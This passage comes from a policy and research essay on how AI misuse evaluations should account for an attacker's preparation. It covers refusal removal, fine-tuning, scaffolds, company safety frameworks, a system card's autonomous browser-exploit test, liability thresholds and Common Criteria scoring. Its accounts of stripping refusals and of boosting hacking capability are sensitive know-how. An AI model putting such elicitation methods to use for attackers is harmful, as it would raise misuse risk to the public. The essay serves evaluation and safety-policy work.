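Misuse evaluators can't adopt this profile as it stands, because it doesn't specify how well the ten professionals could train a model or what data they have. But it does show that a regulator can describe an attacker in a few lines, with numbers. The requirement to protect the weights ends when a company publishes them, which is when an attacker's ability to retrain the model starts to matter most.

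### Company frameworks

OpenAI has changed its approach to fine-tuning. The 2023 beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* named fine-tuning, tailored prompts and "language model programs", an early term for scaffolds, as ways to bring out more capability. Under version 2, from April 2025, testers try to approximate what the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model, using the highest settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best scaffolds available. How far they go depends on the access attackers will have, and the framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

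Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised version 2 for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, as Fortune (2025) reported. The change matters most for hosted models that customers can pay to fine-tune.

Version 2 allows for missed preparation in principle. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework again.

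OpenAI's thresholds also limit the help an attacker may give the model. To reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, a model must either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". A model that could do this only after an expert pointed it to the right component would not reach that level, even though it could be very useful to the expert. In biology, by contrast, the High threshold concerns the help a model gives novices, and the Critical threshold partly concerns the help it gives experts.

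Anthropic is the only one of these three companies to have stated a budget for preparation. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the stronger safeguards of "AI Safety Level 3" for a model that was dangerous immediately or could become so through further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompts. The attacker's budget would be up to $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, and up to $10 million for a $1 billion model. This budget is easy to calculate, but it rises with the developer's training costs, which don't affect how much money criminals have.

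Anthropic later dropped the percentage. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights, and to test models without safety training. Testers also had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. The policy also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up, so it accounted for preparation improving after a test.

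In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a substantially different version 3, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It is organised around Risk Reports, with procedures for publishing them and having outsiders review them. Readers therefore have to look mainly at the Risk Report to learn what attacker Anthropic had in mind for a particular model.

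Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. Under version 3, from September 2025, the company tries to test models with scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with them. The framework's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns attackers with low to medium resources, but it doesn't define those levels in money or time.

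### Government guidance

NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk, AI 800-1, takes its definition of a dangerous model from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition includes models that perform very well at seriously dangerous tasks and models that "could be easily modified" to do so. Removing refusals would clearly count as an easy modification. Extensive retraining by a well-funded company probably would not, but the definition sets no numerical limit on how much work counts as easy. The order also covered models with safeguards, so a company could not avoid the definition by training its model to refuse.

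Britain's AI Security Institute gives its testers a checklist for writing prompts and building scaffolds. They have to find and fix gross failures, make sure the model uses external tools properly and try every prompting technique that could help. They also share negative results to avoid repeating failed experiments, which an attacker working alone would have to run. The Institute also uses elicitation experiments to model what different attackers could do. This is more informative than giving every attacker the same scaffold.

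| | Fine-tuning | Agent programs and outside material | Stated budget for misuse attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, as an example of elicitation | Tools and scaffolds, including known ones for similar models | None, only a match with relevant attackers |
| OpenAI, version 2 | If it will release the weights | Best available scaffolds | None |
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Yes | Scaffolds, tools and prompts | Less than 1% of training cost |
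| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Yes | Whatever a realistic attacker could use | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Not named | Scaffolds and other additions | None |
| NIST draft | "Easily modified" models | Not specified in the definition | None |
| AI Security Institute | Depends on the experiment | Scaffolds and external tools | None fixed |

### What testers did with GPT-6 Astra

A developer may do more or less testing than its framework suggests, and a system card (the safety report published with a model) shows better what testers did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as a lower bound. The testers used prompting and scaffolds where relevant, and for some tests they used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which rarely or never refuses requests.

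OpenAI's scoring of refusals decided the result of one biology test. Astra answered 38 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly (63.3%), which is below the 80% threshold. It refused or avoided another 16, which OpenAI counted as correct, raising the score to 90%. An attacker who removed the refusals would score somewhere between 63.3% and 90%, depending on how many of the 16 answers the model knew. Counting them all as correct is cautious, and it meant OpenAI didn't have to determine that number.

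Removing refusals did not always raise scores. On a test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, the standard model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI compared the higher score with its threshold. On a test of how coronaviruses enter cells, the standard model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, both below the threshold. Taking the higher score is the right way to estimate $A$.

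The biology tests also gave Astra other people's work to use. In one, it had to predict results for 1,100 viral shell variants, using 5,000 laboratory measurements of other variants and the output of an open-weight protein model. It scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. In another, it could use three families of outside biological models. These resources are substantial task-specific advice. The software is free to download, but few attackers would have the unpublished measurements.

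The cybersecurity test *ExploitBench* uses 41 flaws from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, Astra had a description, the repair, and the program before and after the repair. It scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory had helped. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that one. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

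The new test gives a better estimate of Astra's skill with unfamiliar flaws. But the remembered flaw would have helped an attacker whose target had not installed the patch. Knowledge of the flaw comes with the model, so the attacker can use it without preparation.

For the most demanding tests, OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it knowledge or ideas, or steer its research. Astra used OpenAI's standard coding scaffold with web access and up to 64 subagents, copies of the model working on parts of the task. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws in the browser and built a working attack.

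This was close to a test of uniform capability with a large online budget, and it matched the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that people who use agents to look for flaws normally direct them and steer them away from dead ends. Astra succeeded without such help, so the result is strong evidence of what it can do. If it had failed, that would have been weak evidence that an attacker with expert help would fail too.

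The outside testers made different choices. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. On Irregular's main test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra broke none of the fully hardened targets. The two sets of results reflect attackers with different resources, so they aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI reports the online effort for these tests in hours, tokens, attempts or estimated prices, depending on the test, but gives no similar figures for the work that went into the scaffold and the helpful-only versions. Some of Anthropic's reporting has also concentrated on online effort. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers with the EU Code's requirements, lists flexible token limits and pass@5 results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

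### Responsibility for modified models

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers responsible for some of the preparation that other people do. It would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither these models nor their derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass-casualty attacks.

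Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and copies that someone else had fine-tuned. But if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it took on the developer's duties.

That threshold is far above the computation used in the experiments described earlier. An H100 chip performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the number format usual for training, so the eight GPU-hours in Wei and colleagues' study come to about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, a millionth of the threshold. Nearly any fine-tuning by a criminal would therefore have remained the original developer's responsibility.

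The start-up's hypothetical $20 million retraining project, which followed from METR's footnote, might also fall below the threshold. At the $4.50 per GPU-hour that Wei and colleagues' figures imply, $20 million buys about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly half the threshold. The start-up would need cheaper computing or a larger budget before it took over responsibility from the original developer.

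In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's coverage rather than to this rule. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection also applies to any rule that measures preparation only by computing, because a small amount of training on rare data could matter more than a large amount on ordinary data.

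The bill also contained a kind of marginal-risk test. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to what the software could do. In the answer table example, the model contributes nothing, so its developer would not have been responsible.

California's later law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk, and must report how they applied it. The law keeps similar exclusions for public information and other software, but it sets no attacker budget and has no equivalent of the rule on derivatives. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's published framework under this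 law and its public summary under the EU Code.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider responsible for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$, close to the figure in California's SB 1047. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, the EU threshold is ten times higher, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same.

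Both thresholds determine who has legal duties, not what an evaluator should test. If a start-up becomes responsible for a model it retrained, that model is just as dangerous as before, and the original developer may still want to know about the danger before releasing the weights.

### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Security laboratories describe an attacker's effort more exactly using Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smartcards and firewalls. An evaluator tries to break the product and gives each successful attack points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that the attack required. Harder attacks get more points, and the easiest attack found limits the product's rating.

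The guidance for smartcards, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, scores every attack twice, once for "identification" (finding the attack and showing that it works on the card) and once for "exploitation" (repeating it on another card of the same kind). Evaluators assume that a different person repeats the attack, using a script that the first attacker wrote.

The script is advice in the sense used here. Identification is the preparation that produces the script, and exploitation is the online effort still needed by someone who has it.

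Take an invented attack that recovers a secret key by measuring a card's power use. The points come from the 2013 version of the guidance:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month | 3 | Less than a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | Restricted documents | 2 | Public information | 0 |
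| Cards needed | Fewer than ten | 0 | Fewer than ten | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **13** | | **9** |

The attack scores 22 points in total. If no easier attack exists, the card resists attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential, the second-lowest of four levels. The highest level requires at least 31 points.

The same activity can earn different points in the two halves. Less than a day of work is worth one point when finding an attack and three when repeating it, because time matters more when an attacker has to spend it on every card. Using an expert, by contrast, is worth five points when finding the attack and four when repeating it.

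Adding the two halves together hides how easy an attack is to repeat once someone has found it. Suppose a second attack takes several experts more than a month to find, with custom-built equipment, restricted documents and up to 30 cards. That scores 20 points. The result is a program that anyone can run within an hour on standard equipment, which scores only two. This attack also totals 22 points, but it is far more dangerous than the first once somebody publishes the program. An AI evaluator who borrowed the method should therefore report the two scores separately.

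The guidance also has a useful way to account for access that a real attacker may lack. Laboratories sometimes practise on "open samples", special cards on which they can run their own software and bypass some protections. They then add up to six points for finding the attack, depending on how hard it would be for a real attacker to get such a card. AI testers have similar access when they use a helpful-only model. They could add no points if the model's weights are public and many if the model is hosted.

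An evaluator could also score the same attack with and without an AI model. If a model let a proficient person find the power-measurement attack in less than a week, expertise would fall from five points to two and time from three to two. The total would drop from 22 to 18, which would put the card in the lowest level. Comparing the scores for each factor shows which parts of the work the model replaced, so it describes marginal risk in more detail than a single success rate.

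The smartcard point values would not suit AI misuse evaluations, because they reflect laboratories' long experience of attacking cards and nobody has a comparable record of AI misuse. The time scale is also too short, since two months and two years of preparation both score five points. The table does not account for success rates either. A script for attacking a smartcard is supposed to work reliably, but an AI agent may succeed once in 20 attempts.

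It can also be hard to separate finding an attack from repeating it when the advice comes from a model that can adapt the attack. Astra's first working browser attack took 29 hours, but the browser version it worked on turned out to lack some of the usual protections. The testers asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Under the smartcard guidance, all 41 hours would count as finding the attack, since identification includes turning a laboratory result into one that works in practice. But if an attacker had bought the unfinished attack, the last 12 hours would be that attacker's own work, and a rating that assumes a finished script would leave them out.

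## Which preparations should count: the arguments and the possible rules

Smartcard laboratories have guidance to assume that the second attacker has a finished script. AI evaluators mostly have to decide for themselves whether the attacker in their test starts with a finished attack, part of one or nothing.

### The case for counting preparation

The argument for giving the attacker some preparation has three premises and a conclusion:

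1. Attackers choose when to do their work, and can do some of it before the attempt.
2. Work done beforehand can make success more likely or reduce the online effort.
3. A release decision has to hold for as long as attackers can use the model.
4. A test without preparation therefore understates the risk.

Attackers usually have this choice, especially with a downloaded model. But they can't study a particular flaw before they learn of it, and they need practice targets that resemble the real target.

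The evidence that advance preparation helps is mixed. Fine-tuning nearly doubled Qwen 3.5's score on *CyberGym*, but hundreds of extra exercises barely changed gpt-oss's hacking scores. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, an attacker with eight GPU-hours and unlimited retries did best by using the GPU time during the attack. An evaluator therefore has to try a preparation to find out whether it helps.

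Preparation can also expire before the attacker uses it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of a card whose keys stop working within days of the owner reporting it lost. An attack that needs a week to extract those keys is useless, but if the card contains keys shared by a whole system, the attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

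Patching similarly limits how long an attacker can usefully prepare. Suppose 1,000 computers share a newly announced flaw, and every ten days their owners patch half of those still vulnerable. The attacker gets one attempt at each computer and succeeds 2% of the time without preparation or 20% with it. An attacker who starts immediately breaks into 20 computers. After 20 days of preparation, 250 computers are still vulnerable and the attacker breaks into 50. After 40 days, about 63 are still vulnerable and the attacker breaks into about 13, fewer than without preparation.

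In general, if preparation multiplies the success rate by $r$ and the number of vulnerable targets halves every $h$ days, waiting $t$ days is worthwhile only if

$$t < h \log_2 r$$

Here the limit is about 33 days. An attacker who built a good general hacking agent before the announcement doesn't have to wait, so fast patching reduces the value of instance-specific preparation more than that of task-specific preparation.

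A developer cannot reverse a decision to publish a model's weights, so that decision has to hold for longer than other release decisions. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) suggest a safety margin based on how much fine-tuning and other later improvements usually add to a model's capabilities. Evaluators would treat misuse as plausible if the model fails at a harmful task but such improvements could enable it to succeed.

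However, attackers have little reason to use an old model once a better one is just as easy to get. The Qwen model that Wei and colleagues tested still works as well as it did in 2025, but few attackers would choose it now. The decision therefore has to cover the period when the model is one of the attacker's best options. That period may be much shorter than how long copies exist, although a good specialist fine-tune could extend it.

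The conclusion is correct about how often prepared attackers succeed. It may be wrong about marginal risk, because the four-cell comparison showed that advice can either increase what the model adds or make the model unnecessary.

### Objections to counting it

Preparation has no natural limit, so an evaluator who counts a better prompt has no obvious reason to leave out a fine-tuned model, a library of past attacks or, eventually, the answers. Evaluators also can't easily tell when to stop looking for better preparation. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. Testers may conclude that a model can't do something when they just haven't found the right prompt. They cite a finding that adding "Take a deep breath" to a prompt improved a model's performance.

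Limits on cost and size deal with the first part of this objection, as constructivity does in cryptography. For the second part, Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop rising, and showing that they have stopped. Evaluators then know when to stop with one method, but another method might still raise the score.

An evaluator who leaves preparation out still has to decide how much tuning a "general-purpose" setup may include, because somebody designed the test's scaffold in advance. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that this scaffold is only one of many that an attacker might build.

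Another objection is that the advice, rather than the model being tested, may produce the result. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example, although its tests did not involve misuse. The researchers asked strong models to build a harness, a program that surrounds a weaker model and controls what it does. The weaker model then had to answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The strong models could practise on 195 questions with answers, and the researchers then tested the weaker model on 3,900. The best harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49% to 91%. The final test may have included the 195 practice questions, but these could explain at most about three points of the gain.

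Most of the improvement came from ordinary code that sorted questions by type, enforced the answer format and took over reasoning that the model did unreliably. On one of the four sets of questions, the builders found rules that could largely replace the model's own reasoning. A score of 91% therefore reflects the harness and the model that built it more than it reflects GPT-5.4-mini.

This problem affects other kinds of preparation too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it can be unclear whether fine-tuning or a scaffold revealed an ability the model already had or gave it a new one. The training method doesn't show which happened. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), imitating good examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while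 reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

A victim suffers the same harm whether the skill came from the model or from the code around it. The source of the skill matters when deciding how to respond, because restricting a model achieves little if the code works almost as well without it. An evaluator can check this by running the same code with a weaker model, or with none.

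Counting preparation also makes results harder to compare. Two companies got *CyberGym* scores about 15 points apart with GLM-5.1, partly because they used different agent programs. A developer could also make its model look safer by preparing it badly. A standard test without preparation is easier to repeat, so it is worth running as well. But its ranking isn't neutral, since the order of the agents in *BountyBench* changed when they received more information.

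*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that evaluators describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two teams might still differ in how well they prepare a model, but neither could redefine the attacker to suit the scores after seeing them.

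Finally, evaluators can't match every specialist. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) contrasts the limited resources of security laboratories with the effectively unlimited resources of real attackers. AI evaluators are limited in the same way.

However, an evaluation only has to match the attackers it is about, and a large AI company can train models better than most criminals can. Evaluators can also extrapolate. ENISA doesn't expect a laboratory to spend more than three months attacking a card, but lets it rate an attack as needing more than four months if measurements, rather than intuition or lucky successes, justify the estimate. An AI evaluator who had measured success at several levels of preparation could similarly estimate success with more preparation, but could not predict a specialist's new idea this way.

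### Is it always safe to overestimate attackers?

If evaluators can't know what attackers will prepare, they could assume the best possible preparation. The estimate will be too high, but on this view the worst result is some unnecessary protection. Bernstein and Lange call this reasoning a fallacy in cryptography. They compare an attack that takes $2^{60}$ steps to run but $2^{300}$ to find with one that takes $2^{70}$ steps to run and no effort to find. Ignoring preparation makes the first attack look about 1,000 times worse, although nobody will ever be able to use it.

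Their argument depends on three facts. Users have limited resources, so they can't strengthen everything. They can choose between systems and settings, and they try to get the most security from the resources they have. Estimates that ignore the resources an attacker needs for preparation understate the security of some systems much more than others. A user who relies on these estimates may therefore work on a weakness that doesn't exist and leave a real one unfixed.

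Bernstein and Lange show this with DSA, a standard method for digital signatures. DSA calculates with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, and uses a group of $q$ of those numbers, where $q$ is a smaller prime. Some attacks get harder as $p$ grows and others as $q$ grows, and an attacker will use whichever is easier. Increasing either number makes signatures slower to compute.

Suppose a user can just afford a 3,072-bit $p$ and a 256-bit $q$, which people commonly recommend as giving a security level of $2^{128}$. If preparation costs nothing, an attacker can use stored end points, as in the attack on P-256, to exploit the size of $q$ in about $2^{85}$ steps. The user responds by making $q$ longer, and has to make $p$ shorter to keep signatures fast enough. The best affordable balance is then a $p$ of about 2,705 bits and a $q$ of about 330 bits:

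| | 3,072-bit $p$, 256-bit $q$ | 2,705-bit $p$, 330-bit $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Security level if preparation is free | about $2^{85}$ | about $2^{110}$ |
| Security level if attackers pay for preparation | about $2^{128}$ | several bits lower |

The user has made the attacker's work millions of times harder only on paper, because nobody could have done the preparation for the attack on $q$. The usual attack on $q$ already took about $2^{128}$ steps. Raising that to about $2^{165}$ gains nothing, because attackers will now exploit the shorter $p$ instead, and each bit of security lost in $p$ halves their work.

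The user could also make the opposite error. Bernstein and Lange note that a better-prepared attack on $p$ could balance the original sizes again, and a still better one could mislead the user into shortening $q$.

This argument applies well to choosing safeguards. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two filters for a hosted model, one against hacking and the other against fraud. Realistically prepared attackers would succeed 10 times a year at hacking and 30 times at fraud, and each filter would stop half of the successful attacks it covers. An evaluator who gives attackers the best imaginable advice estimates 100 hacking successes and 40 fraud successes, so the developer buys the hacking filter. It stops five attacks a year, when the fraud filter would have stopped 15. The developer chose wrongly because the two estimates were too high by different factors. If the evaluator had tripled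 both realistic figures, the developer would still have chosen the fraud filter.

Research effort can go to the wrong place in the same way, when a threat that works in the laboratory attracts far more attention than attackers' use of it justifies. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier fail. An early paper on them has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematically optimised kind to cause harm in a working system. Some attacks may have gone unreported, and their own paper dates from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about today's hacking agents.

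The argument is weaker for a decision about a single model. If a developer can only release the model or withhold it, an overestimate can't lead it to choose the wrong safeguard, but can lead it to withhold a model that was safe enough. Defenders then lose a useful tool, and some customers will use a rival model instead, which may look safer only because its evaluators gave attackers less preparation. OpenAI's comparison of a retrained gpt-oss with unmodified rivals was cautious for its own release decision, but could have misled a customer trying to choose the safest model.

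Developers also have good reason to leave some margin before publishing weights, because they can reverse a mistaken decision to withhold a model but not a mistaken decision to publish it. Bernstein and Lange's argument is compatible with this, provided that evaluators first make a realistic estimate and then add the margin openly. Their argument doesn't support ignoring preparation altogether. Some models gain much more from preparation than others, so ignoring it also produces uneven errors.

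### Five possible rules

An evaluator could use any of five rules to decide what the attacker may bring. Some have defenders in the literature, and the others are useful mainly for comparison.

- Count nothing prepared for the task. This measures uniform capability. The UK AI Security Institute came close to it when it tested ten models with a simple general-purpose scaffold, but none of the work discussed here defends it as the only measure of misuse risk.
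- Count only what is already public. This has no full defender here either. Security laboratories don't even assume that every attacker knows all public information. Ruiz Gualda quotes a Common Criteria rule that, at the two lowest levels of testing, attackers are not expected to know particular conference papers or detailed university theses.
- Count only what the model produced itself. Wei and colleagues use this rule when they exclude outside help, though they suggest that later studies could allow it.
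- Count what the assumed attacker could obtain within a budget. This has the most support. Microsoft's framework says that the effort put into elicitation should reflect the resources available to attackers, and the EU Code and OpenAI's framework take a similar approach. Few companies give figures. An exception in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* is Magic, an AI company whose 2024 policy describes an attacker with a talented computer science undergraduate's skills, three months and $1 million of computing.
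- Count anything that could exist. This corresponds to the standard definition of security in cryptography, which many theorists defend. None of the AI evaluators discussed here proposes it.

### Six cases

The rules give different answers when applied to actual artefacts. Suppose the attacker has $50,000, three months, ordinary programming skills and a downloaded model. There are six things this attacker might want to use:

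- A private table containing the answer to every exercise in a test. The attacker cannot see the exercises beforehand.
- A copy of the model from which somebody has removed the refusals. It took little work to make, and anyone can download it.
- A specialist version that a company spent $20 million training and then published.
- A short method for breaking a certain kind of system. Human specialists spent $100,000 finding it and now sell copies privately for $5,000.
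- A published account of a flaw in the exact software that the target still runs.
- Notes that the model wrote while working through practice exercises, at a cost of about $30.

The budget rule needs two columns in the table because "within a budget" can refer to the cost of making the artefact or the cost of obtaining it.

| | Nothing prepared | Public only | Model's own work | Budget covers making it | Budget covers obtaining it | Anything that could exist |
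|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private answer table | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Copy without refusals | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published specialist version | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method found by costly search | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published account of the target | No | Yes | No | Depends on the flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Model's notes from practice | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

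It is unclear how the strictest rule applies to the copy without refusals, because removing refusals helps with every harmful task and wasn't done specifically for this one. Many evaluators already use a model without refusals as their default starting point. A developer that tests a model with refusals instead should say so, since this choice alone can turn a high score into one near zero.

Counting anything that could exist admits the answer table, which would hide any difference between a dangerous model and a harmless one.

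The rule that counts only public material gives its lowest estimate when the developer has to decide whether to release a new model, because nobody has yet published a copy without refusals or a specialist version. The estimate rises once people publish those versions, but by then the developer can no longer recall the weights.

A rule that counts only the model's own work excludes the copy without refusals, which anyone can download, so the rule is a poor way to predict what attackers will do.

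For the published account, the answer also depends on whether the test concerns announced flaws or undiscovered ones.

### Making an artefact and obtaining one

The two versions of the budget rule conflict on both the published specialist version and the privately sold method. In both cases the attacker could not have made the artefact but can afford a copy.

Counting the work of making an artefact as part of the attack excludes artefacts that nobody could produce. The stored points for attacking P-256 would be very useful to an attacker who had them, but producing them would take about $2^{170}$ steps. A rule that counted only the work of copying them might allow them, because copying takes almost no effort.

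But charging an attacker the full $20 million for a specialist version that anyone can download would make the attack look impossible when it costs almost nothing. An evaluator should first ask whether anyone has both the means and a reason to make the artefact, which depends partly on the full cost, and then whether the assumed attacker could get it, which depends partly on the price of a copy. The points for P-256 fail the first test. The specialist version passes both, because companies can afford such training and have ordinary commercial reasons to do it, and some publish the results.

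Under an ENISA rule, when a laboratory invents a new type of attack, the time and expertise needed to develop it count towards the difficulty rating until a date set by the certification authorities. An AI evaluator could similarly count the effort of developing a new fine-tuning method until someone publishes it, and afterwards count only the effort of using it.

However, people don't share everything they make. ENISA assumes in its ratings that whoever finds an attack shares all the details, but its guidance calls this a worst case that is not always correct, particularly when rival criminal groups want to make money from the attack. The specialists who found the method in the table might keep it to themselves, since each copy they sell makes defenders more likely to discover it.

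Before a release, an evaluator often has to estimate the chance that somebody will make and share an artefact. Suppose an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with the original model and would succeed 40% of the time with a specialist version. If there is a 30% chance that a company will publish one while the model is still useful to attackers, the expected success rate is

$$0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 19\%$$

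The evaluator should report the 10% and the 40% as well as the 19% average, because the attacker's chance will be 10% until somebody publishes the specialist version and 40% afterwards. The developer may want to plan for the second situation. Readers may also want to replace the 30%, which is a guess about what other companies will do, with their own estimate.

### What an evaluator should disclose

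Evaluators can use different rules if they publish enough for readers to see which one they used. Currently, they often publish too little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft's framework at 75% for how well it justifies matching elicitation to attackers' efforts. The paper gave Microsoft credit for connecting the two, but called for more detail on what resources the framework assumes attackers have and how much computing Microsoft's testers use for fine-tuning.

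Six facts would let a reader interpret most results. The self-training experiment by Wei and colleagues shows what they look like in practice:

| What to disclose | Self-training by Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Preparation budget | About 6 GPU-hours, not counting human work |
| Who made the advice | The model, from its own successful runs |
| How specific it is | Helps with a class of hacking exercises, using none from the test |
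| Online budget | Up to three attempts of 20 rounds each |
| Number of targets | 36 exercises |
| Result without the advice | 58% on a single attempt |

The preparation budget should include staff time and failed experiments as well as computing. If the evaluator used something that other people made, the report should give the resources its makers used, if known, and the resources an attacker would need to obtain it. Readers can then apply either version of the budget rule.

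Evaluators should report who or what produced the advice, which shows whether an attacker would need an expert, a stronger model or only the model under test. They should also report how specific the advice is, which shows whether it would work on another target. If the advice names a particular flaw, they should say whether that flaw was publicly known on the day of the test.

The online budget should include the number of attempts, because pass@5 and pass@100 represent attackers with very different amounts of time and money. Evaluators should also report whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

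"Number of targets" can mean the number of test exercises or the number of real systems on which an attacker could reuse the preparation, and an evaluator should report both. The first shows how precise the result is. The second is needed to calculate the cost per success, and it may be anywhere from one to several million.

The evaluator should use the same online budget to test the model with and without the advice. The 58% in the table is for a single attempt, so readers should compare it with the self-trained model's first attempt, not its best of three. Where possible, the evaluator should also report how well the advice works without the model.

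Evaluators can disclose all of this without publishing the advice. A short description of a tuned prompt or fine-tuned model, including its cost and effect, is enough for readers to interpret a score. Publishing a working copy would save attackers the work of preparing their own.
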